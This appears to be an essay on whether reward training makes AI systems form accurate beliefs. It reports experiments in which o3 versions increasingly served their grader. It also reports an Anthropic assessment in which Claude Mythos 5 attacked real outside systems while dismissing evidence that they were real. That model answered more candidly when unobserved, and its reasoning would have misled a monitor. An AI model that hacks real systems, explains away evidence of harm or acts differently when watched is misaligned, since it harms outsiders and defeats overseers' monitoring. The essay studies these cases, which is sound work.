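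These predictions are about reward-seeking, and neither source measures whether beliefs become more accurate. The same reasoning might extend to some kinds of accuracy. A habit of checking evidence, or of noticing when a prediction has failed, could help in almost any environment, and practice in one might well strengthen it in others. Knowing where the food is in one arena is mostly useful in that arena. If the reasoning does carry over, varied training should favour something like Kornblith's reliable mind more than any particular true belief. This would hold only where accuracy earned reward, since training in 1,200 environments where raters all preferred flattery would favour flattery.

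A reward-seeker would also need accurate beliefs about whatever decides its reward. Højmark and colleagues relied on this in an experiment with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run. They used invented documents to teach the models that the system grading them favored one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. Their beliefs about the grader affected what they did, so a mistaken belief about what it favored could have lowered their reward.

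The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) didn't find the effect when it repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training.

### A model that explained away the evidence

A capable system may fail to use evidence that it is able to recognise. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined security tests in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

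Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. The company first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the truth, investigators showed separate copies of it each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the original model clearly described the evidence as real in only 1 per cent of cases. It treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the investigators asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, whereas the original had to raise the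 question itself. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the model's earlier reasoning and actions affected how it read new evidence.

The model's answers also depended on its audience. When investigators stopped the record at various points and asked whether its actions were affecting real systems, it acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers. This rose to 27 per cent when they presented the question as a private note that its operators would not read. Its internal activity provided weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

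The researchers then reran the model from just before it committed to a harmful plan, changing the evidence it was given. Other AI systems classified most of the results, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact percentages.

| Evidence added | Said that its surroundings might be real | Went on to act outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 11% | About 45% |
| Signs that they were real | 88% | About 45% |
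| Signs that they were simulated | Almost never | About 45% |

The evidence changed what the model said but had little effect on its actions. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the real internet stopped it from carrying out the plan by its original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

In a few places, Mythos 5's reasoning noted that the next step would work whether or not its surroundings were real. A system that cares only about finishing its task would then gain nothing from knowing whether they were real, and if the truth would make it stop, an error like this one can help it finish. The same error would be harmful to a system that also wanted to avoid hurting outsiders, and the effect of the unambiguous statement suggests that Mythos 5 had at least some tendency to avoid hurting them.

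If the model believed what it wrote, its mind resembled McGrath's mixed mind. It knew enough about computers to carry out a long technical task, but it wrongly believed that its surroundings were simulated, and the truth would have been a reason to stop. The error also had the kind of persuasive effect that Trivers attributed to self-deception. One set of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have missed this case because the reasoning led them to classify the surroundings as simulated.

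Little evidence suggests that training directly rewarded the error. Anthropic found biased reasoning in records from its reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, and the investigators found no single cause. Adding more training environments designed to improve the model's conduct made the biased reasoning less common. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, had the lowest rates of it among the models compared. Anthropic studied these incidents because they had gone badly, so they don't show how often capable systems reason in this way.

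### Selection by reward and an agent's own reasons

Natural selection can favour accurate perception in an animal that has no interest in accuracy. Reward can do the same in a network, because training makes rewarded behaviour more common whether or not the system has any reasons. Kornblith and Bostrom are concerned instead with an agent's own reasons for wanting accuracy.

Meinke gives the well-known example of an agent that learned to spin a boat in circles because this brought a high reward. Its designers hadn't intended this, and the agent had no concept of what was rewarding it. It did very well by the standard of its training, but that is no evidence that it wanted reward or looked for better ways to get it.

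The two sources of accuracy should have different effects when circumstances change. Strengthening certain accurate predictions through reward doesn't guarantee accuracy about anything that training didn't test, and the orbit network had learned little about forces. An agent that wanted something and understood that knowledge would help could try to learn what its training had left out.

In Anthropic's assessment, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 first spent a good deal of time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It misread most of what it found and decided that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and immediately stopped its attack, although it carried on in most of the reruns.

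The model searched for information relevant to choosing its actions, as Bostrom would expect. But reward might have only reinforced a habit of testing its surroundings, which would produce the same behavior. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving a system a new goal for which its usual checks are useless and seeing whether it finds another way to learn what it needs.
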